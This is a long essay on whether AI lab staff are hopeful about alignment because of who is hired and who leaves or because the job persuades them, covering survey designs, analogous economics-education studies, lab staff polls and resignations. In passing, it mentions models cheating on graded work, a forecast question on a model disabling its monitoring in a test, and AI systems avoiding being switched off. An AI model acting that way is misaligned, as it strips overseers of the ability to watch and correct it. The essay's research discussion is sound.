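Paul Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better grading of models' work and fixes for their cheating to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AI systems will find the solution. Christiano supports iterative work as a way to make progress, but doesn't expect it to be enough.

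Hubinger's worry has led him to do more empirical work. Most of the work he says the field needs involves experiments, including interpretability research for when people can no longer trust a model's behaviour. He fears that researchers will eventually have to align a model without being able to tell whether they succeeded, and he thinks the best preparation is to practise on model organisms now. The views of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, also don't fit a simple link between empirical research and optimism. He told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break down once models became very superhuman. Greenblatt works outside the frontier labs, so researchers don't need to join one to do this kind of work.

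Optimists don't always end up at labs either. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He did so partly because current models were better aligned than he had expected, so good results can also persuade people who don't work at labs. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he had become so optimistic that he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If others do the same, safety teams will lose their most hopeful researchers.

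These few well-known people show that someone can do iterative work without being optimistic about alignment as a whole, though they can't show how common each combination of views is. Those who do this work share a narrower belief that researchers can learn something useful about much stronger models by experimenting on today's. Soares largely rejects that belief, so a safety team that hires for iterative work would probably screen out people like him while keeping many who are nearly as frightened.

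## What data would separate selection from persuasion

To find out why a lab's staff are hopeful about alignment, researchers would have to start questioning them before they joined. A survey of current employees measures only how hopeful they are now, not what they believed when they arrived, what the people who left believed, or how opinion has changed elsewhere in the meantime.

### Asking the same question at every stage

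The question has to measure how tractable respondents think alignment is. One version would be: "Suppose today's researchers will fail to solve alignment in time. How likely is it that another thousand, with access to frontier models, would succeed?" Leila, the invented engineer, would answer 50%, because she thought the extra researchers could halve the danger. A question about her risk estimate would not measure that belief.

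An organisation independent of the lab could run the study in five steps:

1. Ask everyone who applies, before they hear the result, and ask similar researchers elsewhere who did not apply.
2. Ask people again when they accept or decline an offer, and ask recruits in their first week.
3. Repeat the question every six months, putting it to recruits and outsiders in the same week.
4. Keep asking people who leave, wherever they go next.
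5. Link each person's answers with a code, and show the lab only the totals.

In an invented example, outsiders start at 40% on average and drift up to 43% over two years. Recruits enter at 52%. Those who are still at the lab two years later had entered at 55% and now say 60%. The final gap between staff and outsiders is 17 points, which divides as follows:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
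|---|---|---|
| Entry selection | All recruits at entry, minus outsiders at the start: 52 − 40 | 12 |
| Selective exit | Entry beliefs of those who stayed, minus those of all recruits: 55 − 52 | 3 |
| Membership change | Rise among those who stayed, minus rise among outsiders: (60 − 55) − (43 − 40) | 2 |

A single survey at the end would find only the 60% and the 43%. A critic could then attribute the whole 17-point gap to persuasion, and a defender could attribute it to learning, although working at the lab accounts for only two points. A lab that surveyed its own staff twice would see the average rise from 52% to 60% and might conclude that the job had made people eight points more hopeful. But three of those points come from doubters leaving, and another three from news that moved outsiders just as much.

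Answers from applicants and from people who declined offers show which stages of hiring produce the 12 points of entry selection. Suppose applicants average 46%, people who receive offers 49%, and people who accept 52%. Six points then come from who applies, three from whom the lab picks, and three from who accepts. In that case, a lab that wanted more doubters would do best to start with its job advertising, because who applies makes the largest difference.

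Leavers also matter because the job may have affected them differently from those who stayed. If 30% of the recruits left, they must have entered at 45% on average. Suppose they now say 42%, while outsiders have risen by three points. Relative to outsiders, the leavers have become six points less hopeful and the stayers two points more hopeful. Across everyone who joined, the job would have reduced hopefulness by about 0.4 points on average, even though the remaining staff had grown more hopeful.

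### Stronger and weaker designs

Subtracting the outsiders' drift assumes that recruits would have drifted by the same amount if they had stayed outside. That may be wrong, because people hopeful enough to join a lab may also react more strongly to good news. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing candidates who narrowly got the job with those who narrowly missed it.

Economists have done this with Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor American schools for two years. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) compared finalists who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below. Neither applicants nor staff knew where the cutoff would fall, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs beforehand. Those just above it were 30 percentage points more likely to take part. Because participation differed by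 only 30 points, the researchers multiplied the difference in the groups' later beliefs by about three to estimate the effect of taking part. On a 100-point scale, taking part raised agreement that every child in the country could get an excellent education from 66 to 77.

In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) used the same method on 2007 applicants. A year after finishing, participants were 35.5 percentage points more likely to believe that the achievement gap between richer and poorer children was "a solvable problem". A plain comparison of participants with other applicants would have shown only a 19-point difference.

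These studies closely parallel the worry about AI labs, because people who took a job to solve a problem became more convinced that it could be solved. They are evidence that membership changed people's beliefs, though not specifically that persuasion did. People also learn something about what children can achieve from two years in a classroom, and Dobbie and Fryer could not separate the programme's influence from the effect of simply becoming a teacher. Only 31.2% of the people they contacted responded, and Dobbie and Fryer acknowledged that former participants might answer in a way that flattered the programme.

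This design requires a lab to score its finalists and keep the scores. The lab could get even stronger evidence by using a lottery to assign recruits among teams that would suit them equally well, much as organisers assign debaters to a side. It could also delay some recruits' start by six months, to show how the first half-year affects people who have all accepted the job.

Comparing newcomers with veterans on a single date is much easier but far less informative. In the invented example, new recruits might now enter at 55%, because their views shifted with the news, while veterans say 60%. The job would then appear to add five points, but three of them come from selective exit. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports a real gap that is also ambiguous. In 2022, machine learning researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI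 than more experienced researchers. Experience may reassure people, worried people may leave the field, or a younger generation may have arrived with different views.

The table ranks the designs from strongest to weakest as evidence that the job itself changes beliefs.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for teams or start dates | The effect of one team's work, or of the first months | A lottery between teams misses whatever all teams share |
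| Near-miss applicants | The effect of joining on borderline candidates | Needs scores and a great many applicants |
| Panel of recruits and outsiders | All three parts of the gap | Recruits may react differently to the same news |
| Newcomers against veterans | A mixture of exit, changes in hiring and membership change | Cannot separate them |

The panel is weaker than the first two designs on this point, but it is the only one that also measures selective entry and exit.

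### How economists studied their own students

Economists have argued for decades about whether their subject makes students selfish or attracts selfish students. Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After controlling for sex, age and the rules of each session, the researchers estimated the difference at about 17 percentage points.

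Like a single survey of lab employees, that result alone cannot show whether the training was responsible, so the study also compared students at different stages of their degrees. In the sessions where players could not make promises, economics majors defected about as often in their later years as in their earlier ones, while other students became more cooperative as they neared graduation. Without that comparison group, the training would have appeared to have no effect. The comparison suggests that it may have kept economics majors from becoming more cooperative. But each stage included different students, so the pattern could also arise if the more cooperative ones dropped economics.

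Frank and his co-authors then surveyed the same students in September and December, asking how likely they were to report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became more cynical in one economics class, whose teacher emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a second. They became slightly less cynical in an astronomy class, which had only 30 students. The researchers thought they had stronger evidence that economists differ from other people than that training causes the difference. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, urged researchers to watch what students do instead of what they say or how they play games.

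Later studies did so by using records of donations. Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, followed 28,586 students at the University of Zurich, who could give a few francs each semester to funds for needy and foreign students. Economics students chose to give about 62% of the time, compared with 69% for other students, and were already less generous before their first lecture. They appeared to become even less generous after an exam that ends the first two years. However, many students fail that exam, and the apparent drop reflected a change in which students remained. When Frey and Meier followed the same individuals over time, they found no negative effect of economics training.

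*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) tracked students' donations and economics courses at the University of Washington. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011) reported that about 5% of economics majors gave to a left-leaning campaign group in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For a group lobbying on tuition fees, the figures were 10% and almost 15%. The data covered 8,743 students. Taking economics classes did not significantly reduce later giving by economics majors, but it did reduce giving by other majors.

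If labs work the same way, safety researchers who arrive optimistic will change little, and persuasion will show up mostly among people who joined without strong views, such as engineers and sales staff. A study limited to the safety team could miss it. Bauman also suggested that economics majors may have already changed at school. Future lab employees may likewise pick up their future colleagues' views through reading groups and fellowships before they apply, and a study that starts when they apply would count that persuasion as entry selection.

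More recent results also favour selection, with one exception. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) reports a survey of 207 students at the start and end of a semester. Those taking economics began with a much more favourable opinion of markets than those taking nutrition, but the two groups' views then changed by similar amounts. *Economics students* (Espín Martín) concluded that economics students are self-selected in their preferences but "indoctrinated in beliefs". Only senior economics students differed from others in how they expected people to respond to unemployment benefits. The view that alignment is tractable is also a belief about how the world works, so this exception may be the closest parallel to AI labs, although selective exit could also explain a difference that appears only among seniors.

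### Before-and-after data on AI risk

There is limited evidence on how teaching people about AI safety changes their views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares presented the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Estimates moved most, by about 12 points, among people who knew little about the subject. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

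The audience's risk estimates probably reflected who chose to attend much more than the effect of the event. Their average was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, compared with 16.2% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey was more than two years older and didn't ask people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded. Critics of the labs therefore draw a selected audience too. The event had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares noted that people who had just heard such a talk might feel pressure to report a higher risk.

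An earlier exercise, *Students asked to defend AGI danger update*, had a similar problem. A teacher surveyed two undergraduate classes before and after three sessions on the danger of AI and found that the students became more worried. A reader replaced "AI" in the description with a blank to argue that students would probably react the same way to lessons about any threat. Surveying a third class before and after three sessions on some other danger would have tested that.

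Courses for future safety researchers would be a better source, since many of their students want to work at labs. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports two questionnaires, with 35 and 21 responses, but both were given at the end of the course. Some students said their overall stance had not changed radically, but that relies on their memory of what they used to think. The organisers of Alignment Jams, which are short research events, surveyed attitudes before and after but offered the results only privately. Neither the Harvard event nor the undergraduate survey asked about tractability, so the before-and-after results reveal little about optimism about alignment.

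### Dividing membership change into learning and persuasion

Even a perfect panel could not show whether the two points of membership change came from learning, persuasion or both. A small total could also result from two larger effects that partly cancel, such as a five-point rise from persuasion and a three-point fall from discouraging evidence.

Forecasts can help separate selection from persuasion. Independent evaluators would write questions that resolve within about a year, such as whether a named lab's next model will try to disable its monitoring in a certain test, or whether any model will finish a certain week-long programming task by June. Insiders and outsiders would both give probabilities, and the evaluators would calculate each group's Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it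 doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 100 possible alignment failures, and 40 of them occur. Outsiders can't tell the cases apart and say 40% every time, so their Brier score is 0.24. Insiders say 50% for half of the cases and 5% for the other half. Of the 50 failures they put at 50%, 35 occur, and of the 50 they put at 5%, 5 occur. The insiders score 0.17, which is better, so they know something that outsiders don't. But their average forecast was 27.5%, and 40% of the failures occurred, so they were also too optimistic. A listener should trust their view of which failures are likelier, but raise all their probabilities.

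Lab employees' excess optimism can be attributed to persuasion only if it grew after they joined. If the same people had already underestimated failures by 10 points in their first week, selection at entry would explain most of the 12.5-point error. Evaluators therefore need to collect forecasts from recruits as soon as they arrive and check whether outsiders' errors changed over the same period. If insiders became more accurate without becoming too optimistic, learning would be the better explanation. The test should also include questions about capabilities, because Leo Gao thought that lab employees often underestimate capabilities progress too.

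Many of the test's questions should be about other companies' models, because insiders may already know unpublished results about their own or be able to fix a fault before the deadline. An insider could also pass the test by predicting next year's models accurately and still be wrong about how tractable alignment is for superintelligence.

A more direct test would be to let a randomly chosen half of the outside researchers read a lab's confidential results. The lab would have to include the discouraging results as well as the encouraging ones. If that half became 1.5 points more hopeful than the other half, about 1.5 points of the two-point change from membership would be due to learning and the remaining half-point to persuasion.

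Researchers can also test how much people defer to a source. LISER's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly replaced the mainstream source of a statement with a non-mainstream one, or removed the source. Students' agreement with the same statement fell significantly, although 67% of them claimed to judge arguments only on their substance. The bias was more than twice as large among PhD students. A similar experiment could show lab employees a claim about alignment, attributed either to their own lab or to a well-known critic. Some deference to a lab is reasonable if the lab has been reliable, so the useful measure is whether deference grows faster than the lab's record justifies.

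### Honest answers, fixed wording and enough people

Employees may not say what they think if they fear that their managers will find out. At the Harvard course, a few students felt that recording the sessions discouraged candid discussion, even though their jobs were not at stake. One remedy is to have each employee toss a coin in private before answering a sensitive question, such as whether the lab's approach to alignment will probably fail. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully. So about 20% of employees expect failure, but nobody can tell whether a particular employee said yes because of the coin. In this example, the method needs about six times as many people as a direct question to reach the same precision.

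Small changes in wording can shift answers by more than the effects the study is meant to detect. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 29 years away among researchers who gave a number of years, and 46 years away among those who gave probabilities for particular dates. If a question has to be updated, the surveyors should give a random half of each group the old version and the other half the new one for at least one round.

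Surveying everyone in the same week makes news less of a problem, but the comparison also needs a suitable outside group. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders. Comparing lab staff only with safety leaders would therefore measure the difference between two selection effects. Low response rates add another selection effect. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* had 44 respondents and a response rate of about 38%, and it warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered.

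Sample size may be the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and changes over two years have a standard deviation of 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference from entry selection, a study would need about 70 recruits and 70 outsiders. To have the same chance of detecting the two-point change from membership, it would need about 880 people who stayed and 880 outsiders. With 50 people in each group, the estimate would be two points, plus or minus six, so the study could not show whether the job makes people more or less hopeful. Several labs would have to pool their data to get a more precise estimate, and a safety team of 40 people could not measure so small a change among its own members.

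## What surveys and public statements show about beliefs inside labs

No frontier lab appears to have published a study that tracks recruits' beliefs from before they joined. The evidence on what lab employees believe consists of one-off surveys, an open letter and statements by individuals, and most of it concerns risk estimates.

### OpenAI and MIRI in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found. Its staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. He sent the questions to his colleagues there, to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres, and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

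For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Their answers are roughly estimates of the risk that alignment fails.

| Employer named | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | Some of the 22 below | 21% | 26% |
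| All except MIRI, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

On average, OpenAI's researchers appeared less worried than the rest, but their median was the same as that of the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI. A few low answers could therefore explain the seven-point difference in the averages. In a group of five, one person answering 50% instead of 100% lowers the average by ten points. Nobody named DeepMind as an employer, so the survey has no figure for a second frontier lab.

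The gap between OpenAI and MIRI is much larger, but MIRI attracts people who think alignment is extremely hard, so neither its 80% nor OpenAI's 21% is a neutral benchmark. The results did not separate out people who had recently left OpenAI, whose answers could have helped show whether the more worried staff were leaving.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would see more than a 10% chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems. On the closest question in his later survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017 but accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. If someone who knew these researchers well could misjudge their views by this much, impressions of what lab employees think are a poor substitute for asking them.

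### Why a parallel survey came out lower

In 2020, another team surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers about the risk of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. The average estimate was 23%, and the median was 10%. The question was broader than Bensinger's, so the figure should have been higher than his 40%.

The 17-point difference is partly due to who answered. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Without those five, Bensinger's average would fall from 40% to 35%. MIRI staff would account for more of the difference if some of the people who named no employer also worked there.

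The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number. The other team gave respondents a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. "Existential catastrophe" also sounds more extreme than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and some people may have taken it to mean extinction. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high. Nobody tested how much each factor contributed. Since two surveys of overlapping communities differed by 17 points, a seven-point difference between OpenAI and everyone else is weak evidence.

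### Two questions that came close to tractability

Both teams also asked a question closer to the worry about labs. The 2020 team asked how high the risk would be if people from effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety or governance. The average answer was 32%, compared with 23% for the world as it is, so on average respondents expected this work to reduce the risk by nine percentage points, or 28%. But the question covered policy as well as alignment research, and the team had not invited OpenAI or DeepMind, so the answers can't show whether lab employees believed more strongly in the work than others did.

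In his other question, Bensinger asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would lead to a drastic loss. For comparison, he suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years, well before human-level AI arrives. The average answer was about 30%, compared with 40% for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what people intended. This could mean that respondents expected such an effort to prevent about three-quarters of the danger.

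Individual answers make that reading doubtful. One person answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the other because they considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 73% and 70% because technical research could also prevent dangers unrelated to alignment. Someone who expects ten thousand researchers to solve the problem in two centuries may still think that another thousand at the labs would achieve little in the next ten years. Leila's reason for joining a lab depended on her view of what more researchers there could achieve in those ten years.

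### Surveys of AI researchers in general

Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, not only those at frontier labs. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, with similar shares in industry and academia. Alignment and control, a separate category, accounted for 4.0%.

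Karanam concludes that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with human extinction. The answers are consistent with that, but they don't show that researchers think extinction is unlikely. A researcher who gives it a 10% chance might still name mass unemployment if they consider it nearly certain. Some people who had such dangers in mind may also have been counted under "advanced AI", "safety" or "disempowerment". Adding those three categories to existential risk and alignment gives at most 12%, since one answer could count under several categories.

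The similar figures for industry and academia are little help in judging frontier labs, because industry includes every other company that employs AI researchers. If one industry respondent in twenty worked at a frontier lab, and those people were three times as likely as the others to name existential risk, the industry total would rise only from 3.4% to about 3.7%.

Researchers sound more worried when they have to give a probability. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified people losing control of advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. A single cause of extinction by AI can't be more likely than all its causes together, so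 much of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered each version. A five-point gap between a lab and the wider profession would therefore be hard to interpret unless both had answered the same question.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests another reason to choose a comparison group carefully. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. A lab's safety researchers know these ideas well, so they would probably be more worried than the average AI researcher even if the lab had hired the most hopeful of the people who know them.

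### What Anthropic asked its staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff in August 2026 with those of the American public. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions online. The questions covered AI's capabilities, how widely people would adopt it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save, and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs. These topics don't include the risk of catastrophe or the difficulty of alignment.

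Employees expected much faster progress than the public did. Ninety-one per cent thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Expecting fast progress can give these employees a reason to be pessimistic about alignment, because fast progress would leave less time to solve the problem. An engineer who expects AI to match the best scientists by 2030 thinks there are four years to find a way to supervise it, while one who expects this in 2060 thinks there are more than thirty.

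The results on jobs give a small hint about whether insiders are more optimistic about AI's effects. Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was very similar in the two groups. So for a given level of AI capability, staff did not seem to expect less harm to jobs than the public did. Anthropic did not ask about catastrophe, so the results don't show whether the same holds there.

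The comparison has some weaknesses even for capabilities. Roughly three-quarters of the company's employees did not take part. Between 12% and 21% of the public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Public opinion was also changing, and when the pollsters asked another 7,613 US adults in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

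### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public letter of warning to the US government from employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and it later passed 1,300. The signatories include Jared Kaplan of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines.

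They wrote that there was "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. A person could want those tools while thinking that the present speed is acceptable. Some news coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from the CNN news service, said that the employees urged the government to slow AI down.

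A signature also doesn't show how large a risk the signer sees. Schulman signed partly to establish that many people see a possible need for coordination. Another signatory, Dawn Song, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software, a danger that can be serious without threatening human survival. Nor can the letter show how common these views are. Its 1,300 signatories would equal only about a quarter of Anthropic's staff, and they came from several companies, some much larger than Anthropic. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers, or never seen the letter.

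The letter gives some evidence of whether its signatories think alignment is tractable. They wanted the option to "buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which makes most sense if they thought the time could be put to good use. People who consider alignment easy have less reason to ask for a delay, and those who consider it hopeless might prefer a permanent ban. The letter should therefore appeal most to people who find the problem difficult but solvable, as the worry about labs would predict. But it would also appeal to a pessimist who wanted time to negotiate a permanent ban, so we can't tell from the signatures what the signatories believe about alignment research.

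### What Hubinger and Marks said

In September 2026, two senior Anthropic researchers responded publicly to Jacob Coxon's resignation. One of them, Evan Hubinger, gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

Hubinger gave a lower limit and a deadline, so his estimate of the risk over a longer period could be much higher. It is also only one person's estimate. His statement that colleagues share the fear is better evidence about the company, but he used the word "could", so someone who gave extinction a 1% chance can agree with it.

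Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported. He also said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

If Marks is right about seniority, his observation counts against the simplest version of the persuasion story, in which people grow less afraid the longer they work at a lab and the more they have to lose, but it does not rule persuasion out. For example, if people who joined a lab in its first year put the risk at 40% when they arrived and now put it at 25%, while recent recruits arrived at 10% and still say 10%, the senior staff would be more worried than the juniors even though the job had made them much less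 worried. Early recruits to Anthropic mostly came from the AI safety community, so it is plausible that they arrived more worried than later recruits. Senior people may also have seen more alarming evidence, or less worried people may have been more likely to leave. Marks gave no figures that would help to choose between these explanations.

Both men had reasons to keep quiet, since Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and its senior staff stood to gain if investors were enthusiastic. A wish to make the company's products sound powerful can explain talk of extinction, but it doesn't easily explain why a research leader would admit that his employer has no plan for its central problem. People may also give lower estimates in public than they believe. Bensinger thought that an expert who calls a danger likely risks sounding like a crank, and sounds more sober calling it unlikely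 but worth worrying about.

### Worried about what?

The 2026 statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that people at frontier labs deny the danger. But, like Amodei's risk estimate, they are consistent with labs attracting people who think the danger is fixable. Hubinger, for example, is frightened and has no plan he trusts, yet he leads a team looking for one.

The surveys do not test that claim either, because none measured views on alignment's tractability among enough lab employees to compare them with anyone else's.

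| Survey | Lab employees shown separately? | Risk estimate? | Tractability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | Only a few, at OpenAI | Yes | Indirectly |
| The parallel survey, 2020 | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Karanam | No, only industry as a whole | No, only the main worry | No |
| Sacher and colleagues | Yes, 1,334 at Anthropic | No | No |

There is even less evidence about whether employees trust their own lab more than its rivals. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, which suggests that people who decide what a lab does commonly see their own lab as more responsible. But the letter's signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so at least some insiders doubt that their own lab's good intentions are enough. Neither source shows how many employees trust their own lab more, or whether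 they would still work there if they didn't.

These surveys and statements don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed after joining a lab. Anthropic could find out more easily than most, since it got answers from 1,334 employees in four days. If it asked them how tractable alignment is, and two-thirds answered again two years later, it would have about 890 people to compare with a similar number of outsiders. Those samples would be just large enough to detect an average change of two points, but the comparison would miss any effect the job had already had on the views of employees who joined long before the first poll.

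## Who leaves frontier labs, and what they say changed

When people who are less hopeful about alignment than their colleagues leave a lab, the remaining staff are more hopeful on average. However, the best-known people to resign from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave reasons other than pessimism about alignment. They said they had lost trust in the company's leaders, or no longer thought their lab's attempts to stay ahead of rivals made the world safer.

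### When departures raise the average

The size of the effect depends on how many people leave and how much they differ from everyone else. If a fraction f of the staff leave, the average among those who stay rises by

f / (1 − f) × (average of all staff − average of leavers).

Suppose a lab's staff put the chance of solving alignment in time at 60% on average. If a tenth of them leave, and those people average 40%, the average among the rest rises by 2.2 points. If the leavers instead average 75% and want to found start-ups, the average among the rest falls by 1.7 points. If the departing tenth is split evenly between the two groups, the average rises by only 0.3 points, but the remaining staff agree more because the lab has lost people at both extremes.

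Small differences in how long people stay can shift a lab's average opinion over the years. Suppose a lab hires equal numbers of hopeful and doubtful people, and each year loses 10% of its hopeful staff and 20% of its doubtful staff. If the lab stays the same size, two-thirds of its staff will eventually be hopeful. If it doubles every year, the hopeful share will be only about 52%, because most employees will be recent hires. OpenAI grew about that fast after November 2023, from roughly 770 employees to 1,700 within a year. At such a lab, hiring affects average opinion much more than resignations do, except perhaps among senior staff.

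Labs don't publish retention rates split by employees' views on alignment, and a company-wide rate would not show whether doubters leave faster. The best-known figure for safety staff is former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, reported by Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left. The estimate covers only that group and does not show what the leavers believed or how quickly other staff were leaving. Shaya Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. If 3% of its staff left in a year, and they were 20 points less hopeful about alignment than average, the average among the remaining staff would rise by only 0.6 points.

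### Leaving one lab to build another

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had lost trust in its leaders. That is different from losing comparative trust, because someone can think their own chief executive is careless and still think every rival is worse. The founders evidently believed they could do better. Global News describes them as a breakaway group that pledged a more safety-centred approach to building AI.

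The OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic didn't leave because they thought alignment was hopeless, since their new company's research plan depends on making progress on it. Their exit probably left OpenAI with a staff that was less worried about AI on average, but that staff may also have been less hopeful about alignment research. Those who left became Anthropic's first staff, so their resignations were both selective exit from OpenAI and entry selection at Anthropic.

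Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team's job was to solve alignment before anyone built AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Leike described his team as "struggling for compute" and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after the two men left.

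Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's priorities. He had been optimistic about alignment in 2022, moved to Anthropic after he resigned, and by 2026 was more optimistic than ever. His departure removed an optimist from OpenAI, but it was also bad news about whether OpenAI would solve alignment, because a solvable problem may go unsolved if managers give other teams the computing power it requires.

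Some departures involved no change of belief. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the superalignment team, was on a two-year leave from his university, due to end that summer. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had come as a shock, and he planned to spend his remaining months on safety work such as watermarking, which marks AI output so people can identify it later. A count of departures from the team would include both men, although only Leike left in protest.

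Leaders of safety work continued to leave OpenAI over the next two years. A timeline by Gizmodo includes Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for human-level AI; Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health; and Josh Achiam, who had led a team that seems to have replaced the superalignment team. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble. Adler objected to the race itself, so moving to a competitor would not have resolved his objection. The timeline gives people's roles but not their views on alignment, so it can't show whether OpenAI was losing the people who doubted alignment would succeed.

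### February 2026

At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) found that they shared ethical concerns, though their exact reasons for leaving varied.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote the most widely read letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He was proud of his work and felt he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at the company, which he said faced constant pressure to neglect what mattered most. Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when it published its report.

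Sharma's letter suggests that he had become less confident that Anthropic would live up to its values, but it isn't evidence that he had changed his mind about how hard alignment is. He planned to write and study poetry, and the letter was at least as much an account of what he wanted to do with his life as a warning about AI, which is how newspapers treated it. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, posted under the name mrinank, he said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so much attention.

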